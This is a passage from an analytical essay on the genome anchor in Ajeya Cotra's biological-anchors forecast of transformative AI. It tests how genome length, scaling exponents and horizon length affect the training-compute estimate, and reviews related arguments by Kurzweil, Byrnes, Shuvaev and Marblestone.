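On the other interpretation, the model is an ordinary network with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the genome limits only how much of its training has to involve long tasks. The model would learn mostly from quick feedback, such as predicting the next word. It would need slow feedback, over months or years, only for whatever evolution had to build in over many generations, and the small size of the genome suggests that this isn't much. Cotra found this version more plausible but was still somewhat sceptical,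 and gave the whole hypothesis a weight of 10 percent.

### The formula

The genome anchor and the three neural network hypotheses all use the same formula:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that would be the time it takes to process three or four words, since people read about that many per second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵, and she multiplied it by ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

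H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This can be judged almost immediately for a model that predicts the next word, but may take a full ten-minute match for one that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Feedback in evolution came about once a generation, through whether an animal reproduced, so Cotra let H range from about 1 to 32 subjective years for the genome anchor. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 5.5 years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds.

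P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs, each one horizon long. The exponent α sets how quickly that number grows with P. Cotra used about 0.8, so doubling the parameters multiplies the number of data points by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

These figures are enough to work out how many data points the genome anchor requires. Dividing the median of 3 × 10³³ operations by F and H gives

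3 × 10³³ / (10¹⁶ × 1.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁹

A model with 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters would train on slightly more than two data points per parameter. Each data point lasts about 5.5 years, so training would cover nearly 10 billion subjective years of experience.

K must then be about 140. The medians of the three neural network hypotheses imply values between about 80 and 830, so the published figures determine K only to within a factor of about ten. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the median for the genome anchor as about 10³³ operations instead of 3 × 10³³, which would mean slightly less than one data point per parameter. When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux". The uncertainty about K doesn't affect comparisons between species, because K is the same for all of them and cancels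 out.

### Putting in other genomes

If F, H, K and α stay the same, replacing the human genome with one r times as long multiplies the answer by r^0.8. For an onion, r is 16/3, or about 5.3, so the multiplier is about 3.8. The table shows the same calculation for other species, counting one parameter per byte as Cotra did. The last column shows the multiplier if α were 1.

| Genome | Length (Gb) | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of human estimate | Multiple if α = 1 |
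|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 0.1 | 25 million | 2.0 × 10³² | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Honeybee | 0.25 | 63 million | 4.1 × 10³² | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Chicken or raven | 1.2 | 300 million | 1.4 × 10³³ | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Mouse | 2.7 | 675 million | 2.8 × 10³³ | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Human | 3 | 750 million | 3.0 × 10³³ | 1 | 1 |
| Onion | 16 | 4 billion | 1.1 × 10³⁴ | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Axolotl | 32 | 8 billion | 2.0 × 10³⁴ | 6.6 | 11 |
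| Marbled lungfish | 130 | 33 billion | 6.1 × 10³⁴ | 20 | 43 |
| Fork fern | 160.5 | 40 billion | 7.2 × 10³⁴ | 24 | 54 |

The table is absurd as a ranking of minds, since it makes the raven's genome less than half as demanding as the human one and the axolotl's nearly seven times as demanding. But these differences are small by the forecast's standards. Even the fork fern's genome raises the genome anchor only from a tenth of the medium-horizon median to slightly more than twice that median. No genome in the table brings the anchor close to the short-horizon or long-horizon median.

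The effect on the overall forecast is smaller still. The genome anchor has a weight of 10 percent, so using a different species' genome can change the overall probability that a given amount of computation would be enough by at most ten percentage points.

Cotra also allowed the number of parameters to vary by about three orders of magnitude either side of 7.5 × 10⁸, from 750,000 to 750 billion. These limits correspond to genomes of 3 Mb and 3,000 Gb. The range includes every animal genome in the earlier table, from the roundworm's to the marbled lungfish's, as well as those of the onion, the fork fern and the bacterium *E. coli*, and the doubtful record for *Amoeba dubia*.

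Cotra treated the length of the human genome as known and copied the margin from her estimate of how much larger or smaller than a brain a transformative model might be. The margin reflects uncertainty about how human designs compare with evolved ones and wasn't meant to allow for differences between species. Still, it is so wide that the choice of species makes little difference. The roundworm and lungfish genomes differ 1,300-fold in length, only about half the margin's width on a logarithmic scale.

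### Counting a tenth of the genome

Cotra took the figure of 750 megabytes from Wikipedia and wrote that it seemed "not very uncertain" to her, though she had not looked into it. The figure is very reliable as a measurement of genome length. In a footnote, she conceded that a more careful version would estimate what fraction of the genome is relevant to brain development and how human-designed architectures compare with a genome, but she left the number at 7.5 × 10⁸ for simplicity.

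Probably about a tenth of the human genome is functional, which would leave 75 million parameters. The estimate then falls by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, to about 4.8 × 10³² operations. That is slightly more than the honeybee's figure in the table, which counts the bee's whole genome. Counting only functional human DNA therefore changes the estimate more than replacing the human genome with an onion's.

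| What counts as a parameter | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Each bit of the human genome | 6 billion | 1.6 × 10³⁴ |
| Each byte, as in Cotra's report | 750 million | 3.0 × 10³³ |
| Each byte of the compressed genome | 561 million | 2.4 × 10³³ |
| Each byte in a functional tenth | 75 million | 4.8 × 10³² |
| Each byte in the 1.2 percent that codes for protein | 9 million | 8.7 × 10³¹ |

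The first row is included because there is no biological reason to count one byte as one parameter. A byte covers four base pairs only because computers group bits in eights. Using bits instead raises the estimate about fivefold, more than switching to the onion genome does.

Counting only a tenth of every genome would lower all the estimates in the species table by the same factor, so the axolotl would still rank above the human. To correct the ranking, the share counted has to differ between species. If the marbled lungfish has about as much functional sequence as a human, which its relatives' ordinary gene counts make plausible, its share would be around 0.2 percent and the 20-fold gap would disappear. The correction therefore needs an estimate of functional sequence for each species, and once that is available, genome length is no longer needed.

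### The price of a mouse

Cotra considered one other species, the mouse. She noted that mice and humans have essentially the same number of base pairs, so representing a mouse would also take about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Earlier in the report, she had argued that a network a tenth the size of a mouse brain might be able to learn new video games as well as a person does, and that training an ordinary network of that size would cost about $200 million. She calculated that if the genome set the number of parameters, training a model with this ability in 2020 should have cost far less.

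For this calculation she set F at 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and allowed one data point per parameter, each lasting one subjective hour:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ = 2.7 × 10²³ operations

Cotra priced this at $2.25 million. That is less than three times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system that she estimated had cost about $1 million to train. Several companies could easily have afforded it, and researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complicated new skills within minutes of experience. Cotra thought this was substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

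The evidence is weaker than it looks because building the model takes the right design as well as enough money, and Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly find a genome-like architecture. Their failure in 2020 could mean that the genome is the wrong guide to the number of parameters, or just that nobody had found the right design.

The model that could transform the economy takes about 11 billion times as many operations to train as the mouse-level one. None of that difference comes from the genome, since P is the same in both calculations. It all comes from what Cotra assumed about brains and feedback. F accounts for a factor of 100,000, and H for about 48,000, because a data point lasts 5.5 years instead of an hour. The remaining factor of about two comes from the number of data points per parameter.

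The same method gives odd prices for other genomes. A learner with a raven's genome would cost about $900,000, less than half as much as one with a mouse's. One with an axolotl's genome would cost $24 million, and one with a marbled lungfish's about $98 million.

### Uncertainty about the exponent and the horizon

The species multipliers depend on α, and the value of 0.8 was soon revised. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained language models of many sizes to find the best balance between parameters and data. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion of their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the number of data points appears to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so α is close to 1. With α at 1, the onion would raise the genome anchor 5.3-fold instead of 3.8-fold, and the marbled lungfish would raise it 43-fold.

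This matters much more for the neural network hypotheses than for the genome anchor. According to the same comment, a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times as much computation as Cotra had estimated, because (10⁵)^0.2 is 10. The genome anchor's model has about as many parameters as models that existed in 2020, so its estimate requires little extrapolation and the exponent has little effect on it.

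Language may be a poor guide anyway, since the genome anchor assumes feedback that arrives after years. That is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) tested the assumptions behind Cotra's formula on several games and on a simple task of recognising handwritten digits. It measured how the best model size grows with the computing budget, and the exponents ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8. If the best size grows as the budget to the power x, then

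α = 1/x − 1

so the range for α is 0.25 to 1.5. With the lowest value, the marbled lungfish would raise the estimate less than threefold, and with the highest it would raise it nearly 300-fold. The researchers warn against taking their exponents literally, because the training runs were noisy and some of the models were undertrained. They think it possible that careful measurement would give an x of about 0.5 everywhere, which corresponds to an α of 1.

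The amount of training needed also varied between tasks. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on the digits. In Cotra's formula, that difference would enter through K and H. It is larger than the 370-fold difference between the roundworm and the fork fern in the species table, so extrapolating from the wrong task could cause a larger error than choosing the wrong organism.

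The digit task gave some support to the way Cotra used H. The researchers could make the model pay attention to rewards over a longer or shorter period without changing anything else, and they counted how many attempts it needed to reach 99 percent accuracy. The number followed

a + bh

where h is the horizon and a and b are constants. Once h is large, doubling it nearly doubles the training, as Cotra assumed. When h is small, the constant a dominates and the horizon hardly matters. But each digit in this task was independent of the one before, which is rarely true of a real task that takes years.

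*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) is more pessimistic about extrapolation. In its experiments, average reward did not extrapolate well to larger training runs, but a rating similar to the one used for chess players did. The paper argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks. If so, a formula fitted to the tasks of 2020 may not apply to a task that takes a subjective generation.

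The right value of H is also hard to determine. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it can take years. By the formula, learning to run a company should need up to 100 million times as much training. But someone learning to run a company gets most of their feedback much sooner, and a model can start with short tasks and move on to longer ones. The author tentatively concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the cost of training transformative AI. Cotra had also called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, at least for the neural network hypotheses.

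### How the forecast had fared by 2026

Cotra combined the six hypotheses with forecasts of how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on it and how fast algorithms would improve. According to Epoch AI, the result was a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052 and about an 8 percent chance before 2030. In 2022, she brought her own median forward to 2040.

By early 2026 even that looked late to many people. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that most forecasts then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It credits Cotra with correctly expecting AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, and with roughly predicting how fast spending would grow and computing would get cheaper. Her serious mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when they became about 200 percent more efficient.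 She had based that estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, and had said she spent less time on it than on any other major part of the model.

Cotra's forecast implied that effective compute, the amount of computation available adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to the figures in Astral Codex Ten, it actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, so the error compounds quickly.

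By a rough calculation, the mistake about growth mattered several times as much to the genome anchor as any mistake about which genome to use. The largest language model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10²³ operations to train. At 3.6-fold growth a year, effective compute would rise from that level to 3 × 10³³ in about 19 years, reaching it in 2039. At 10.7-fold, it would take about ten years, if growth did not slow down. Using the marbled lungfish's genome would delay the date by about two years and four months at the slower rate and by 15 months at the faster one. Using an onion's would delay it by a year or less.

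For the same reason, the forecast's record hardly tests the genome anchor. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the result barely changes if only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days is kept. The forecast would therefore look much the same without the genome anchor. If transformative AI arrived around 2030, that would fit an anchor based on the human genome, one based on the onion's, and several of Cotra's other hypotheses about equally well.

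Some later forecasts have replaced the biological quantities. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress separately, much as Cotra did, but it uses scaling laws measured in neural networks to bound the computation a transformative model would need.

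## What the comparison across species does and does not prove

Genome length can't be used to estimate how complex intelligence is, because other forces determine a genome's length. The comparison across species is still compatible with the more modest claim that whatever humans inherit through their DNA fits into about 750 megabytes. We can conclude very little from the comparison about how many parameters an AI model needs, since that depends on which part of an AI system the genome resembles.

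### Three uses of one number

In arguments about intelligence, people use the length of the human genome in three ways:

- as an estimate of how much information it takes to specify an intelligent brain
- as a ceiling on how much of that information people inherit through DNA
- as the number of parameters that an AI model with similar abilities would need

An estimate has to rise and fall with the thing it estimates, and genome length doesn't. The human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage 6 million years ago. If it had since gained DNA as fast as the South American lungfish lineage, at 371 Mb per million years, the human genome would now be about 5.2 Gb long, and the estimate would be 1,300 megabytes instead of 750. Nearly all of the extra DNA would be copies of transposable elements.

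Even then, people would inherit at most 1,300 megabytes of instructions, though that limit would be less informative. The large genomes of lungfishes and onions don't disprove the limit, because a genome can't hold more instructions than its size allows, even if most of it is junk.

Comparing species can lower the upper limit on how much genetic information some abilities require. If several animals share an ability, the shortest genome among them must be long enough for it. A chimpanzee's genome takes 750 megabytes, but ravens match chimpanzees on many tests with 300, so the inherited instructions for passing those tests need at most 300. The honeybee's 63-megabyte genome is enough for learning "same" and "different". No other living species has human intelligence, so this method can't lower the limit for humans.

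### Rules instead of a wiring list

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) treats genome size as an approximate upper limit on what one generation passes to the next, and compares it with the information in a brain's wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a list of which ones connect needs at most 302² bits, or about 91,000. Its genome could hold 2,000 such lists. The wiring of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, well over 100,000 times what the human genome can hold.

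The human genome therefore can't list the brain's connections one by one. It can hold rules for making them, and a rule can be much shorter than its result. "Connect to your four nearest neighbors", an example from Shuvaev and colleagues, specifies a grid of any size. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) similarly describes the genome as specifying a developmental process that builds a brain able to learn.

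The ceiling can be written using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints something:

K(brain, given the cell, experience and chance) ≤ 2G + a small constant

where G is genome length in base pairs and the answer is in bits. The word "given" matters a lot here. An adult brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections, and if each holds about a byte of information, the genome's 750 megabytes could account for less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. The rest has to come from repeated patterns, accidents of growth and a lifetime of learning.

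*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* also predicts that species should depend more on experience as their brains outgrow their genomes. That is plausible when comparing a worm with a human. But a ratio of brain complexity to genome length has the same fault as length itself. It would make an axolotl look less constrained than a raven only because the axolotl has more inactive transposable elements.

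### Kurzweil's 50 million bytes

The best-known attempt to use the ceiling to make a forecast came from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2010. According to a critical article on Gizmodo, he started with 3 billion base pairs, or about 800 million bytes by his rounding, and said that lossless compression would reduce them to 50 million bytes. He attributed half of that to the brain and converted the 25 million bytes into about a million lines of code. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes his conclusion that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

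Real compressors don't come close to Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome. The neural-network program that reduced the human genome to 561 megabytes left it 11 times as large as he said it would be. His figure is more reasonable as an estimate of functional sequence. If 5 to 11 percent of the genome is functional, the functional part comes to between 38 and 83 megabytes. He attributed half of his figure to the brain, but that is a guess, since nobody has measured the brain's share.

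In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) objected that the information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts. He wrote that you can't count the transistors in an Intel chip and then announce how little information it takes to create an operating system and computer games. This is a good objection to a claim about adult brains, because experience adds information that the genome doesn't contain, just as programmers write software separately from the chip.

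Kurzweil had limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post that mostly sides with Myers, replies that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs light to develop properly, depth perception needs two working eyes, and the language areas need speech. That makes Kurzweil's wording untenable, but a ceiling can account for this by counting only the instructions for using light and speech to build a brain. Anyone who applies the ceiling to AI then has to give the model comparable experience or explicitly specify what a child would learn from it.

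Both critics also attack Kurzweil's argument that the brain consists of a few modules repeated billions of times, pointing out that each copy has its own connections. They're right, but the differences between copies must come from the genome, from experience or from chance. Any that come from the genome are already encoded in its 750 megabytes.

Kurzweil's biggest mistake was calling the compressed genome "a level of complexity we can handle", because a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger explains in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* that growing a brain takes little information compared with describing the finished one, but that nobody can predict the result without growing it.

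Mathematics has much smaller examples. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One with five internal states and two symbols takes about 46 bits to specify. Among the machines of that size that eventually stop, the longest-running one takes 47,176,870 steps. No general method can predict what such machines will do without running them. So even if the inherited recipe for a brain were only 25 megabytes, researchers might take a very long time to find it or understand why it works.

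### The egg and the womb

In the online discussion of Cotra's draft, one commenter objected that a genome is just half of the code and is useless by itself. The commenter argued that biologists with the DNA of a small dinosaur probably couldn't grow one using an ostrich as the mother, because the DNA works only with the right cell machinery and hormones.

The commenter then suggested that most of the information is probably in the genome, because one kind of womb is enough to produce all the inherited variety among humans. Another participant pointed out that this shows only that the differences between people are in the genome. Most of what it takes to build a human brain may be the same in everyone, and that part could still come from the womb. Some very premature babies grow up neurologically normal, so the womb probably adds nothing essential in the last 10 to 15 weeks, but it could still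 do so in the earlier months.

A better answer is that the mother's genome contains the instructions for her womb and her eggs, so the 750 megabytes already include them. The process still never starts from DNA alone, because every egg comes from an earlier living cell. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, present a similar case, since many are written in the language they translate. The source code of such a compiler contains all its instructions but is useless to someone who doesn't already have a working copy.

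Cells do inherit some things besides DNA sequence, such as chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Most estimates make this a small addition, and it would have to be enormous to matter next to 750 megabytes. The larger difficulty appears when the recipe moves from a cell to a computer:

length of a computer recipe ≤ length of the genome + length of a program that does the cell's job

All animal cells read DNA in much the same way, so the last term makes little difference when comparing a raven with a human. It could be large for a computer. A programmer could in principle simulate the chemistry from the laws of physics, which are short, but the calculation would be too large for any computer. A practical shortcut might take far more code, and nobody knows how much. The human ceiling of 750 megabytes therefore applies to DNA read by a living cell, and a computer may need more or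 less code than that.

### Parameters or settings

Cotra's genome anchor also compares bytes of DNA to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The anchor has two readings, and she was more doubtful about the one in which researchers design a compact, brain-like model. One of her reasons was that researchers can succeed with an ordinary network without knowing much about how brains work. Cutting its parameters more than a millionfold would be a large step towards writing the program by hand, and they would need to know much more to do that.

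Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, questioned the analogy itself. He argued that a genome is like the settings and learning algorithm that researchers choose before training starts, and that the brain's synapses, the connections that change as a person learns, are like the trained parameters.

| In biology | In the genome anchor | In Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | The trained parameters | The learning algorithm and its settings |
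| Synapses in an adult | What the model retains during one run | The trained parameters |
| One lifetime | One of many runs within training | The whole of training |
| Many generations | The whole of training | Researchers trying different settings |

Byrnes's analogy fits how ordinary AI models store what they have learned. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times the number of bytes in the human genome. Those parameters hold facts and grammar that a person would learn from experience. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also compares AI training with learning in a lifetime. Animals take billions of learning steps but lose the results when they die, and evolution then only slightly shifts the mix of inherited traits. AI training changes the parameters directly and keeps the changes.

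The choice of analogy has a huge effect on the forecast. Byrnes guessed that researchers would need 10 to 100 full training runs to find good settings, though he said the guess wasn't based on anything in particular. Cotra set the lifetime anchor at about 10²⁷ operations, roughly 1,000 times the 10²⁴ in a human lifetime. If each run took that many, the total would be 10²⁸ to 10²⁹, which is 30,000 to 300,000 times less than the genome anchor's median. Another commenter, reading roughly from her charts, thought this would bring the date for a 50 percent chance of transformative AI forward to about 2035. Replacing the human genome with the marbled lungfish's changes the genome anchor only about 20-fold.

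A reasonable defense of the anchor assumes that a transformative model needs some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning from few examples, and that training has to search for that ability. The systems of 2020 lacked it. Cotra estimated that GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and that the StarCraft player AlphaStar had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. If people can't find a more efficient learning algorithm through thought and small experiments, they may need to use far more computation to find one than Byrnes supposed. Byrnes thought the truth lay between the two analogies, but much closer to his own.

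Comparing species isn't enough to decide between them, but it can rule out a general law that a brain needs as many parameters as its genome has bytes. The roundworm is a counterexample. A network with one parameter for every possible connection between the worm's neurons would have 91,000, while its genome has 25 million bytes. This count leaves out the inner workings of each neuron, but those would need a great many parameters to close the nearly 300-fold gap. No similar check is possible for humans, since nobody knows how many parameters a human-like mind needs.

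### Networks that grow from smaller networks

Experiments with artificial networks give more direct evidence on whether a short genome-like code can replace a long list of connections. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, with about 2,000 parameters, to predict the strength of each connection in the first from labels on the two neurons it joined. They set the first network's connections to the predicted strengths, trained it further, and repeated the cycle.

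The small network learned to generate a large one that recognised 94 percent of new digits before any further training, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained network. At 1,038-fold compression, the generated network still recognised 79 percent. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to the 10 percent expected from guessing, so the arrangement of the connections mattered.

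This shows that a short description can encode a working skill. It is weaker evidence that finding one takes little computation, because the method also adjusted all 600,000 parameters of the large network during the search. The brain would also need far more compression, at least 130,000-fold if each connection corresponds to one parameter and the whole genome is available to encode them.

Compressing one skill doesn't necessarily help a network learn others, either. The digit network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. On harder problems, Shuvaev and colleagues found that compression did help networks learn new tasks. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, among networks with internal memory, those generated from a compressed code did as well as directly trained ones on two kinds of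 task. It suggests that a network's size may be partly independent of how hard its task is. If so, an ordinary network's parameter count may overstate what its task requires.

These experiments give the genome another role, as a code for the network's starting connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, one of Shuvaev's co-authors, argues in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* that AI lacks such a code and has to learn everything from scratch. In one project from his laboratory, a simulated worm was much faster at learning to swim when it started with part of a real worm's wiring. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the genome as a source of both starting connections and learning mechanisms. That seems more realistic than giving it only one role, but it makes a single conversion from bytes to parameters even harder to justify.

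### Smaller recipes

Other versions of Kurzweil's argument count only part of the genome. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, from Neural Networks and Deep Learning, starts from the 125 million base pairs that differ between humans and chimpanzees, and assumes that half of this information concerns the brain. That gives 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes, the equivalent of 25 million English words. Most of these differences probably do nothing, so the figure is likely too high as a measure of what sets human brains apart. It could also leave out the essential principles of intelligence if humans share them with chimpanzees, which the author considers possible.

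An experiment on newborn ferrets provides better evidence for a compact recipe. A team led by Mriganka Sur rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed a map of visual directions, though a less orderly one than usual, and the ferrets could respond differently to lights flashing from different directions. This suggests that the same learning rules serve sight and hearing, so the genome needn't specify separate rules for each. But the tests measured only very basic vision. Many specialised brain regions and behaviours are also much the same in all people, which suggests that the genome specifies more than one general learning rule.

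A newer version tries to account for those specialised instincts. In late 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, suggested that evolution mainly stored reward functions, the rules that tell a learner which outcomes are good or bad. He said a reward function can be a single line of computer code, so a thousand of them would take up little space. He also gave the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes. That is four times too high, because it counts each base pair as a byte, but the error doesn't weaken his argument, since the correct figure is smaller.

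His guest, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, drew on Byrnes's theory that one part of the brain learns and another part steers it with innate reactions. Someone may be born tending to flinch at small, dark things that skitter towards them. The learning part comes to predict the flinch, and eventually the word "spider" alone can trigger the prediction. The genome has to specify the flinch and the learning process, but not the word.

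Marblestone cites surveys of mouse brains that found many more unusual cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex. That fits a cortex built from a fairly short, repeated plan. The surveys don't measure the plan's length, and when Patel asked how many megabases the brain's instructions take up, Marblestone said he didn't know. At Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes per line of code, a thousand lines would take only 25 kilobytes, but that figure excludes the learning algorithm and everything needed to grow the brain.

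### If only the human genome counts

The best defence of the genome anchor is that the genomes of other species, such as lungfishes and onions, are irrelevant to it. Only the human genome has produced human intelligence, so a forecaster who wants to know what human intelligence takes should look at that genome alone. This avoids the absurd rankings that come from applying the formula to other species. The onion test also doesn't apply, since the human figure doesn't depend on the function of an onion's DNA.

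But accepting the defence means dropping the idea that genome length tracks intelligence, and without that idea there is no reason to expect the human figure to be close to the amount required. The human genome was long enough, but that doesn't show how much shorter it could have been. Its length is only an upper limit based on a single case, and the evidence that most human DNA is junk suggests that this limit is far above the amount required.

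Cotra instead used the figure, 750 million, as the middle of a range from 750,000 to 750 billion parameters. The figure is a ceiling on the size of the recipe, so it belongs at the top of the range for the recipe. The upper half of her range makes sense only if human designs need more parameters than evolution's did, which may be true, but we can't learn that from a genome.

If a tenth of the genome is functional and a tenth of that concerns the wiring of the brain, the recipe is 7.5 megabytes, a hundred times below the ceiling. The second tenth is only an assumption, and the true figure could be ten or a thousand times below the ceiling. With Cotra's exponent of 0.8, a recipe a thousand times below the ceiling lowers the training estimate about 250-fold, to 1.2 × 10³¹ operations, close to her median for a brain-sized network with quick feedback. That would bring the date forward by a little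 over four years at the 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute that her forecast implied, or by a little over two years at the 10.7-fold growth that Astral Codex Ten's figures give.

Genome length still limits how much information evolution can pass down. The genome is too small to hold a separate value for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, so nobody has to search for that many numbers to reproduce what evolution passed down. This conclusion would only be stronger if the instructions that build a brain were a thousand times smaller than the genome. But genome length sets no minimum, so a forecaster who wants to know how little information might be enough would need to measure those instructions, or find a learning algorithm that works with fewer.
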